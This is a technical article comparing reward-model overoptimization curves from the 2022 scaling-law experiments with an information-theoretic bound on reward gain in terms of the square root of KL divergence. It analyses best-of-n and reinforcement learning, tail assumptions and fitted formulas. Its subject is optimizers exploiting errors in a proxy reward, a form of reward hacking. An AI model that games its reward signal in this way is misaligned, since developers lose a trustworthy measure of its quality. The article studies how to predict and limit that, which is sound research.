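# Reward overoptimization curves compared with the square-root-of-KL bound

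## What is being compared, and how is distance from the starting model measured?

Reward overoptimization occurs when a language model keeps getting higher scores from a learned reward model while the quality those scores are meant to measure stops improving and then drops. Developers use reward models because human judgement is expensive. People compare pairs of responses, one model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then tune a second model to produce responses that the first one scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls and fitted it as a function of the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model has moved from its starting point. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*,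 proved a bound that uses the same square root. If extreme rewards are rare enough under the starting model, tuning can raise the mean reward by at most a constant times that root.

The experimental curves and the theorem both use distance from the starting model as the horizontal axis, so they can be compared. If the curves match the theorem, developers might be able to predict how hard they can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. A mismatch might expose a false assumption about extreme errors. Either conclusion depends on the measured distance, which is calculated from a formula for one common optimization method and estimated from noisy samples for the other.

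### Policies, rewards and errors

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before optimization. The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model, which the optimizer tries to increase, and the gold reward is the score that researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. Ideally the gold reward would come from people, but fitting a curve takes far more labels than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a large fixed reward model instead.

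Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable, because adding a constant to every score does not change how a model ranks responses. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero. They also scaled the gold scores to unit variance and rescaled each proxy's scores so that the implied preference probabilities fitted those of the gold model. On this common scale, the proxy error of a response is its proxy reward minus its gold reward.

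The gain in a score is its mean under the optimized policy minus its mean under the reference policy. The gap is the proxy gain minus the gold gain, which equals the increase in mean proxy error. The square-root-of-KL bound applies to the gain in any score whose extreme values are rare enough. Proxy error is also a score, so the bound applies to the gap, and therefore to overoptimization, when extreme proxy errors are rare enough.

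One riddle in the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses from the reference policy, "A sponge" had the highest proxy reward, at 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Among 100 responses, the highest proxy reward was 0.90, for a sentence about a swirling tornado with a gold reward of −0.34. The proxy error therefore rose from about −0.25 to 1.23. Among 30,000 responses, an answer about potholes had the highest proxy reward, and the gold reward was back up at 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

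### Two ways of optimizing

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it defines a distribution over responses, so it counts as a policy. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so any order-preserving transformation of the reward leaves the outcome unchanged, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out.

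Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, usually through proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats from the updated model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe a common addition to the reward, a penalty on KL divergence that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

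### KL divergence and the nat

Write π for the optimized policy and π_ref for the reference policy. The KL divergence K is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

K = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

With natural logarithms, used throughout here, the unit is the nat. For experiments with many prompts, researchers compute K for each prompt and average.

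Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and optimization changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The log ratios are −0.92, 0 and 1.39. Weighting them by the new probabilities gives K = 0.2 × (−0.92) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.32, so K is not a distance in the everyday sense.

The square root of the KL divergence K, written d, behaves more like a distance than K does. Moving a coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a K of about 0.020, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.7 gives about 0.082. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples K, so d roughly doubles. Gao and colleagues gave this quadratic behaviour as their reason for plotting against d.

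*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post about the mathematics of best-of-n, gives an example that makes a nat easier to picture. If a policy samples from the reference policy until a response lands in a chosen set, K is minus the log of the set's probability under the reference policy. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping the best 37% of responses, and ten nats to keeping the best one in about 22,000.

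### Why rare responses matter

The tail of a score is the far end of its distribution under the reference policy. Its important property is how fast the chance of exceeding a threshold shrinks as the threshold rises. The chance of landing five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million for a normal distribution and about 1 in 400 for an exponential one. The two distributions can have the same mean and variance, and a few hundred samples might not distinguish them well at the extreme.

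The difference matters under optimization because K depends on the log of a probability ratio. If optimization raises a response's probability from 0.001 under the reference policy to 0.1, and scales the others down by the same factor, K is about 0.37 nats. That is the same as in the three-response example, although this response has become a hundred times more common. If its proxy error is 20 and every other response has an error of zero, the mean error rises from 0.02 to 2. A prior check of 300 responses sampled from the reference policy would have missed this response about three times in four.

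### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, K depends only on n, provided that no two sampled responses ever coincide or tie in proxy reward. A response's rank u is the fraction of reference responses whose proxy reward is no higher than its own. For a single draw from the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. The highest rank among n draws is below u only if all n ranks are, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹.

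This density is also the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response of rank u. Putting it into the definition gives

K = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log u du.

Integration by parts turns the last integral into −1/n, and so

K = log n − (n−1)/n.

A policy that kept only the top 1/n of responses would have K = log n. Best-of-n has a K almost one nat lower when n is large, because the response it selects sometimes falls outside the top 1/n. K does not depend on the proxy's scores, so a good reward model and a useless one give the same K at the same n.

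| n | K (nats) | d = √K | Mean rank u of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.999 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.99998 |

The number of samples that best-of-n needs grows quickly with d. Increasing d from 2.43 to 3.16 takes sixty times as many samples, and reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n experiments therefore cover only small values of d, and OpenAI accordingly recommends the method only for small amounts of optimization.

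### When responses repeat, the formula is an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula as an equality in a footnote, and later experimenters, including Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues, used it to compute their best-of-n axes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so for large n the policy almost always returns the better one, and K cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing with n, and at n = 1,000 it gives d = 2.43 for this policy, when the true value is 0.83.

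The error comes from treating rank as continuous. A response with positive probability occupies an interval of ranks from a to b, where b − a is its reference probability. Best-of-n gives it probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The real probability ratio is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over that interval, but the formula uses the varying density instead. Because x log x is convex, averaging first can't increase the KL divergence, so the formula gives an upper bound.

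Mroueh proved the same inequality using the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between them. He represented a reference reward as a non-decreasing function of an exponential random variable, and the best-of-n reward as the same function of the largest of n such variables. The divergence between the exponential variables is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Where the function maps a range of values to a single reward, it loses information and K falls. Mroueh obtained equality under conditions that include infinitely many responses, a different reward for each, and a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution of rewards. His inequality also covers some cases in which different responses have the same reward, which the proof by Beirami and colleagues excludes.

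Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has probability above δ under the reference model, the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a billion, that is about 0.002 nats at n = 1,000, too small to see on a plot. At n = 60,000 the bound is 7 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much, though the true error can be far smaller. In their examples with equally likely responses, the formula stayed accurate as long as n was well below the number of responses. It should usually be accurate for long free-form answers too, since a hundred-token response in which every token had probability one half would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

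The formula can be loose for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested a few hand-picked prompts on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and for "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Their reward was the response's log-likelihood under the reference model, which makes the most common answer win and tends to produce a large discrepancy. They saw similar trends when they rewarded brevity instead. They also propose an estimator that uses the winning response's probability under the reference model. It tracked the true K closely in their examples, but the claim that its average never falls below the true K remains a conjecture, supported by tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

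A published best-of-n curve that mixes in prompts with few distinct answers therefore has its points too far to the right, at a larger K than the policy's true value. Overstating K also makes the ceiling at each of those points too high, so the curve can appear to have more room beneath the ceiling than it really has. A curve that rose above the ceiling on such a plot would still violate the bound, because the true ceiling is lower than the plotted one.

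### Reinforcement learning has only estimates

No comparable formula exists for a policy trained with PPO. Computing K exactly would require summing over every possible string, so practitioners sample responses from the current policy and average the log ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and that it can be negative even though the true K never is.

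In the three-response example, one sample in five has a log ratio of −0.92, and the standard deviation of the log ratio is about 0.89, more than twice the K of 0.37 that the average estimates. A hundred samples would leave a standard error of about 0.09. Near the start of training, where K is small, the estimate may fall below zero, leaving d undefined.

A popular remedy, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages zero when the two policies can produce the same responses, and adding it prevents any single sample from being negative. In the example, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.30. But it isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance, which Amini and colleagues found can be unbounded. Their own estimator samples responses, computes the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position,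 using the whole vocabulary, and adds these up along the response. Its variance is never higher than that of the plain average. In a test with GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it gave the steadiest estimates of the methods they compared.

Even with better estimates of K, best-of-n and reinforcement learning would not be directly comparable at the same K. Stiennon and colleagues found that human labellers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward as similar in quality, although the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and suggested that a policy can change in ways that increase K without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. K alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized, and the two methods need separate fitted curves, even though the upper bound at a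 given K is the same for both.

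## What does the sub-Gaussian bound predict?

The same upper bound applies to best-of-n and reinforcement learning because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced. A single derivation gives upper bounds on the proxy gain, the gold gain and the gap between them.

### Deriving the ceiling

Subtracting any score's mean under the reference policy gives a centered score s, whose mean under the optimized policy π is the gain. For a positive number λ, the moment-generating function M(λ) is the average of exp(λs) under the reference policy. The exponential gives high scores extra weight, which increases with λ, so M(λ) depends heavily on the upper tail.

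Now define a comparison policy by exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(λs) and rescales the results to sum to one:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λs(y)) / M(λ).

Putting π_λ into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = K − λ × gain + log M(λ).

A KL divergence can't be negative, so

gain ≤ [K + log M(λ)] / λ.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every policy with finite K and every positive λ, and the two sides are equal only when π is π_λ.

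The score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log M(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies the condition with equality. Inserting it into the inequality gives

gain ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

The gain on the left does not depend on λ, so every λ gives a valid ceiling and the lowest ceiling is the most useful. With K = 8 and σ = 1, λ = 2 gives a ceiling of 5, λ = 4 gives 4, and λ = 8 gives 5 again. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at λ = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal. Their sum is

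gain ≤ σ√(2K) = √2·σ·d.

Mroueh's proof follows essentially these steps. Plotted against d, the ceiling is a straight line from the origin with slope √2·σ, and doubling the ceiling requires four times the KL divergence.

Tilting a normally distributed score puts the policy exactly on the bound, because it shifts the mean by λσ² with a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats. Best-of-n comes close. For a standard normal score, the best of 10 has an expected score of 1.54 where the bound is 1.67, and the best of 1,000 has 3.24 where the bound is 3.44. No algorithm could do much better at the same K, and Mroueh stresses that only a reference policy with heavier reward tails could raise the bound.

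### What σ measures

σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the error. The two can be equal, as they are for a normal distribution, but σ can also be many times larger. In the earlier example of a rare response with a proxy error of 20, the standard deviation is 0.63, while the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 5.4. At that example's K of 0.37 nats, this σ gives a valid ceiling of 4.6 on the rise in mean error. Using the standard deviation instead would give a ceiling of 0.54, which is too low because the mean error actually rises by 1.98.

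A score confined to a range of width b is always sub-Gaussian, with σ no larger than b/2. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because a reward model usually ends in a linear layer, whose output has no built-in limit. But a model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so a fixed reward model's scores for them are bounded, and some finite σ exists for every real system. That σ may depend on responses too rare to appear in any sample, which would make the ceiling valid but much too high to be informative. Calling a reward sub-Gaussian is therefore useful only if σ is close to the spread that researchers can measure.

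### The bound's origins in selection bias

The same square root appears in a bound on the bias from selectively reporting results. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, considered an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and chooses which to report after seeing the results. If the error of each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the average bias of the reported estimate is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise.

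In one of their examples, a researcher has blood samples from 1,000 people, correlates the activity of 2,000 genes with weight change, and reports the gene with the highest correlation. A choice among 2,000 genes can carry at most log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, of information, so the bias is at most 3.9σ. If the researcher had picked the gene in advance, the mutual information I and the bias would both be zero. Selecting a response for its high proxy reward creates the same problem. Part of the reward is error, and the selected response tends to have above-average error because that error raised its reward.

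Mroueh took the version for policies from a lemma in *Concentration Inequalities*, a 2013 textbook by Stéphane Boucheron, Gábor Lugosi and Pascal Massart. The lemma also works in reverse. If every possible policy has a gain of at most σ√(2K), then log M(λ) is at most λ²σ²/2 for every positive λ. A single policy above the line refutes the assumed σ, but testing policies and finding them all below the line doesn't prove it, because an untested policy could lie above it.

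### Four ceilings

Applying the result to the proxy reward, the gold reward, minus the gold reward and the proxy error gives four predictions:

- proxy gain ≤ √2·σ_proxy·d
- gold gain ≤ √2·σ_gold·d
- gold loss ≤ √2·σ_gold·d, where the loss is minus the gold gain
- gap ≤ √2·σ_error·d

The upper bound on gold loss depends on the lower tail of the gold reward, because responses with very low gold rewards could lower the mean. If the lower tail is much longer than the upper one, researchers can use a separate, larger σ for the loss.

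The upper bound on the gap also gives a lower bound on the gold gain, which is at least the proxy gain minus √2·σ_error·d. A developer with a reliable value for σ_error could compute this lower bound from the proxy rewards and K, without collecting gold labels for the optimized policy. In practice, a reliable value is hard to get, for the reasons given above.

Each prediction is an upper bound over all policies at a given K, so a particular optimizer may fall below it. For instance, a policy that increases K without affecting any score has no gain. Russo and Zou give a statistical counterpart, in which an analyst uses the value of one estimate to decide which of the others to report. If the estimates are independent, the choice carries a lot of information about the noise in the first estimate but none about the noise in the reported one, so it introduces no bias.

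On a plot against d, the ceilings on gold gain and gold loss form a wedge that opens to the right from the origin. A gold curve can climb, level off, fall back to zero or go negative without leaving the wedge. The theorem limits the gain separately at each K, so it doesn't predict whether the curve will peak or where.

Other constraints may keep a policy well below the gold ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who trace the square root back to Russo and Zou, add a limit set by the amount of preference data. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and a dataset holds M comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction p of all responses are possible answers to any given prompt. They prove that

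gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% from 500 times as much data. Beyond a K of about 13 nats, further optimization can't raise the combined limit even with the larger dataset. Aouad and colleagues also show that, with suitably chosen comparisons and a suitable reference policy, optimizing a proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit. Their independence assumption is strong, because real reward models learn about one response from comparisons between similar ones, and the single number p represents that only crudely.

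Mroueh gives a different refinement for when the tails under the optimized policy are also known. Swapping the two policies in the derivation gives a second ceiling, σ_π√(2 × KL(π_ref ‖ π)), where σ_π is the sub-Gaussian parameter under the optimized policy, and the lower of the two ceilings applies. The second ceiling rarely helps for best-of-n. At n = 1,000, the reversed divergence is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 in the usual direction. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and σ_π can't be smaller than that, so the second ceiling is at least 15.6, far above the original 3.44.

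### Averaging over prompts

Experiments report averages over many prompts, which differ both in their spread of scores and in how far optimization moves the policy. Write σ_x and K_x for the values at prompt x. The gain at that prompt is at most σ_x√(2K_x), and the average gain is at most the average of this product. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its two factors, then gives

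average gain ≤ √(average of σ_x²) × √(2 × average of K_x).

Russo and Zou use the same step for estimates with unequal variances.

The bound should therefore use the average variance within prompts as σ². Pooling the scores from all prompts would add the variance between the prompts' mean scores, which is large if some prompts get high scores whatever the response. Optimizing the policy can't exploit that variance, because the policy has no control over which prompts it receives. Suppose researchers scale pooled scores to a variance of 1, half of that variance is between prompts, and the scores at each prompt are normally distributed. The correct σ is then 0.71, and a ceiling drawn with σ = 1 would be 41% too high.

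The average gain also depends on how an optimizer divides its KL divergence among prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts have normally distributed scores, with σ_x of 1 and 3, and the average K is 8. The average σ² is 5, so the ceiling is 8.94. Tilting both prompts with the same λ uses 1.6 nats on the first and 14.4 on the second, and reaches the ceiling. Best-of-n has the same K at every prompt, apart from the effect of repeated responses. With 8 nats on each prompt, the ceilings are 4 and 12, so the average gain can't exceed 8. A best-of-n curve can therefore fall short of the averaged ceiling for a reason unrelated to the tails.

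### A Gaussian example

Suppose that the gold reward and the proxy error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. The proxy reward is their sum, so its variance is 2. At K = 8, the ceiling on the proxy gain is √2 × 4 = 5.66, and the ceiling on the gold gain, the gold loss and the gap is 4 each.

Tilting towards the proxy multiplies probabilities by exp(λ × gold reward) × exp(λ × proxy error). The gold reward and proxy error stay independent, and the mean of each rises by λ. Each shift adds λ²/2 nats of KL, so K = λ², and K = 8 gives λ = 2.83. The proxy gain is 5.66, which equals its ceiling. Half of it is a gold gain of 2.83, and the other half is a gap of 2.83.

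| Policy at K = 8 | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted towards the proxy reward | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Tilted towards the gold reward | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tilted towards the proxy error | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tilted towards minus the gold reward | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Ceiling | 5.66 | 4 | 4 |

The gap stays below its ceiling because the optimizer uses only half of its KL divergence to raise the error. The other 4 nats go towards raising the gold reward. To reach a gap of 4, a policy would have to use all 8 nats on error, and its proxy gain would drop from 5.66 to 4. Optimizing only the proxy doesn't lead to that policy, since a moderate increase in both components takes less KL divergence than a large increase in one for the same proxy gain.

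A developer who knew only that the proxy gain was 5.66 and σ_error = 1 could conclude that the gold gain was at least 1.66. The true value is 2.83. Best-of-n needs about 8,100 samples to reach the same K and produces a similar proxy gain of about 5.4, split equally between gold gain and gap.

The example extends to any scores with a joint normal distribution. Tilting towards the proxy then raises every other score by its own ceiling multiplied by its correlation with the proxy. Here the correlation between error and proxy is 0.71, so the error rises by 0.71 × 4 ≈ 2.83. Correlations under the reference policy are fixed, so every gain is linear in d. The gold reward may rise steadily, or fall steadily if it is negatively correlated with the proxy, but it can't rise and then fall. A peak in the gold curve therefore requires either scores that aren't jointly normal or an optimizer that doesn't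 simply tilt towards the proxy. Heavy tails are one way for joint normality to fail, but a relationship between gold and proxy reward that changes at high scores would also produce a peak, even if every tail were sub-Gaussian.

### How heavier tails change the growth law

For an exponential distribution, log M(λ) becomes infinite at a finite λ. The distribution belongs to the sub-gamma class, defined by

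log M(λ) ≤ λ²σ² / [2(1 − cλ)] for λ between 0 and 1/c.

The constant c sets the scale of the exponential part of the tail. Putting this condition into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and minimizing again, now at λ = √(2K)/(σ + c√(2K)), gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K) + cK.

The linear term overtakes the square-root term at K = 2σ²/c². For an exponential score with a standard deviation of 1, σ and c are both 1, so the crossover is at 2 nats. At K = 8 the bound is 12, three times the bound for a normal score with the same variance. The most any policy can achieve at that K is about 10.4, and best-of-n achieves about 8.6. With σ = 1 and c = 0.1, the crossover would be at 200 nats. At K = 10, which is about the most best-of-n can reach with 60,000 samples, the linear term would add only 1.0 to a square-root term of 4.5.

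Russo and Zou have a related bound for errors that satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition only when |λ| < 1/b. With K in place of mutual information, their bound is bK + σ²/(2b). It is loose at small K because they fix λ at the endpoint 1/b instead of minimizing over λ. When K < σ²/(2b²), the minimizing λ is within the permitted range, so the ordinary square-root ceiling still holds.

The sub-Weibull condition covers a wider range of tails. A score X is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if the probability that |X| exceeds t is at most 2exp(−(t/b)^θ) for some scale b. Sub-Gaussian tails correspond to θ = 2 and exponential tails to θ = 1, while values below 1 include tails that fall more slowly than any exponential.

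In best-of-n sampling, the highest score is likely to be near the threshold that one draw in n exceeds. Setting exp(−(t/b)^θ) equal to 1/n gives t = b(log n)^(1/θ). Since K is close to log n − 1 for large n, the gain grows like K^(1/θ). From best-of-10 to best-of-1,000, the expected maximum of a normal score roughly doubles, while the threshold for θ = 1/2 rises ninefold.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this argument in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They measure distance with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n. Their upper bound on the gain is a constant multiple of (Rényi divergence + a constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant, so it has the same order of growth. They also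 show that this order is the best possible, because the expected maximum of n independent Weibull variables is at least 63% of b(log n)^(1/θ). Their constants grow quickly as θ falls, so the theorem is more useful for predicting the shape of the growth than its size.

| Upper tail under the reference policy | Example | Growth of the ceiling | Holds for | Effect of quadrupling a large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
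| Sub-Gaussian | Normal | σ√(2K) | Every policy | 2 times |
| Sub-gamma | Exponential | σ√(2K) + cK | Every policy | Nearly 4 times |
| Sub-Weibull, general θ | Weibull | Order K^(1/θ) | Best-of-n | About 4^(1/θ) times |
| Sub-Weibull, θ = 1/2 | Square of an exponential variable | Order K² | Best-of-n | About 16 times |

The gain from best-of-n is still bounded when θ is below 1, because best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. But when the upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential, M(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, and a limit on K alone doesn't bound the gain, even if the limit is small.

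## What did the original 2022 experiments measure, and which curves fitted?

Two years before Mroueh's proof, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported a roughly linear relationship between the proxy reward and d, the square root of KL, for much of training. Anthropic had used PPO to train dialogue assistants with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Policies of different sizes gave roughly parallel lines when the same reward models were used to train and score them. Later that year, Gao and colleagues added a separate gold reward and fitted formulas to its rise and fall.

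### Why the proxy reward starts as a straight line

Bai and colleagues explained the line by considering a small change to the reference policy. Multiply each response's probability by 1 + εv, where ε is a small number and v varies from response to response, with an average of zero so that the probabilities still sum to one. Expanding the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

K ≈ (ε²/2) × average of v².

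The gain in a centered score s is ε times the average of v × s. The gain grows with ε and K grows with ε², so the gain grows with the square root of K:

gain ≈ √(2K) × (standard deviation of s) × (correlation between v and s).

If the reference policy already had the highest possible reward, no small change could improve it, so the slope would be zero. Bai and colleagues saw no reason to expect that, because nobody had yet optimized the policy for reward.

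The argument works for any score with a finite variance, however heavy its tails, so a straight line near the origin is not evidence that a reward is sub-Gaussian. A policy reaches the steepest possible slope there, √2 times the score's standard deviation, by changing probabilities in proportion to the score.

Bai and colleagues inferred from their straight lines that most of the training stayed in this small-change region. That inference is weak because, in the Gaussian example above, the proxy gain is linear in d at every K, including values far too large for the approximation. Their runs typically stayed below 100 nats, a range that includes very large changes. At K = 25, the log of the probability ratio averages 25, which corresponds to a response becoming 72 billion times more likely. The change at each token can still be small, since 25 nats spread over 250 tokens is 0.1 nats per token.

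They also made what they called a bolder guess, that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given KL. Mroueh later proved a bound of this form for sub-Gaussian rewards.

The same experiments contained early signs of overoptimization. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first model and checked them with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second model's were lower. Larger reward models were more robust. The second model is an imperfect check because, as Bai and colleagues point out, both models may make the same mistakes.

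OpenAI reported that in its own work, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats of KL before the true objective started to fall. At small amounts of KL, best-of-n improved the true objective more per nat than reinforcement learning did. With WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, though OpenAI notes that best-of-64 also got to visit many more websites.

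### An experiment with a known gold reward

Gao and colleagues took their setting from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. The policies were GPT-3 models already trained for two passes on human-written answers, and most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. The reward models were GPT-3 models with an added output for a single score. The gold reward model was InstructGPT's, which has 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because they were barely better than chance and didn't follow the trend.

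To train the proxies, the researchers generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and always labelled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, however small the difference. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and reserved 10% for validation. In earlier trials, they had sampled the labels with probabilities based on the gold model's confidence, which gave noisier results.

Noise-free labels record which response the gold model scored higher but not by how much, so the proxy scores needed rescaling. Gao and colleagues rescaled them after the experiments, using validation labels that included the gold model's confidence, and expected this to have little or no effect on the reinforcement learning results. The vertical axis of their plots is in standard deviations of gold reward.

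Because the gold reward is itself a model, the experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxy, or differences between the gold model's scores and what people want. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues added that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their largest proxy was half that size, so the improvement they measured with larger proxies may come partly from the proxies becoming more like the gold model.

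### Getting a best-of-n curve from one set of samples

The obvious way to estimate the gold reward at a given n is to run best-of-n many times and average the results, but this wastes samples. OpenAI describes a more efficient estimator, which Gao and colleagues also used. Draw N responses to a prompt, rank them by proxy reward from worst to best, and consider every possible subset of n responses. The response with rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its share of the wins is

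w_i = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the average gold reward under these weights. With four responses and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

One set of N responses gives an estimate for every n up to N, and each estimate is correct on average. But neighbouring points share responses, so their errors are correlated and the curve can look smooth even where it is inaccurate. At n = N, the top response gets all the weight, so the estimate for each prompt depends on one gold score. For any single prompt, the best-of-n curve is therefore noisiest at its far end, where the decline should be clearest.

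### The two formulas

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain R with

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning with

R = d(α − β log d).

In each formula, α sets the initial improvement and β the later decline. The two methods have separate coefficients, and β values aren't comparable between them. The best-of-n formula can be written as α√K − βK, which is a square-root term minus a term linear in K.

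Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms on their whole collection of curves, across proxy sizes and amounts of data, rather than by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by predicting the results up to n = 60,000 in advance.

The formula for reinforcement learning has an obvious defect. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which becomes infinite as d approaches zero, while the small-change argument above requires a finite slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the formula probably fails near the origin. They tried two alternatives with a finite slope there:

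- d(α − β log(1 + d)) extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient.
- d(α − βd^γ) also needed a third coefficient, and the best fits had small values of γ.

The small values of γ help explain why they chose the logarithm. As γ approaches zero, (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d, so a power law with a small γ is almost the same curve as the logarithmic formula over the measured range, and the logarithmic formula has one fewer coefficient. The best-of-n formula is the same power law with γ = 1. In these formulas, the penalty on each unit of d grows in proportion to d for best-of-n but only logarithmically for reinforcement learning.

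### Where the curves peak

The gold gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the gain is βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gain | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
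| Slope at the origin | α | Infinite |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| d where the gain returns to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The paper plots the maximum best-of-n gold scores predicted for different proxy sizes, but the caption gives the maximum as α/(2β), which is the location of the peak rather than its height. The error remains in the 2023 version. Since α is a reward per unit of d and β is a reward per unit of d squared, α/(2β) is a distance, not a score. The caption's formula gives the correct score only if α equals 2.

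Gao and colleagues published their coefficients in plots, not in a table. Suppose, for illustration, that a best-of-n curve has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The gold gain peaks at 0.8 standard deviations when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. It returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. The caption's formula would give a maximum score of 2, which is 2.5 times the correct value.

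If reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 7.4, or 55 nats, with a gold gain of 1.48. Reducing β by 10%, to 0.18, moves the peak to d = 10.3, or 106 nats, and raises the gain there to 1.86. The same 10% reduction in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 nats to 4.9. Because the peak's location for reinforcement learning depends exponentially on α/β, a small error in a fitted coefficient can produce a large error in the predicted stopping point.

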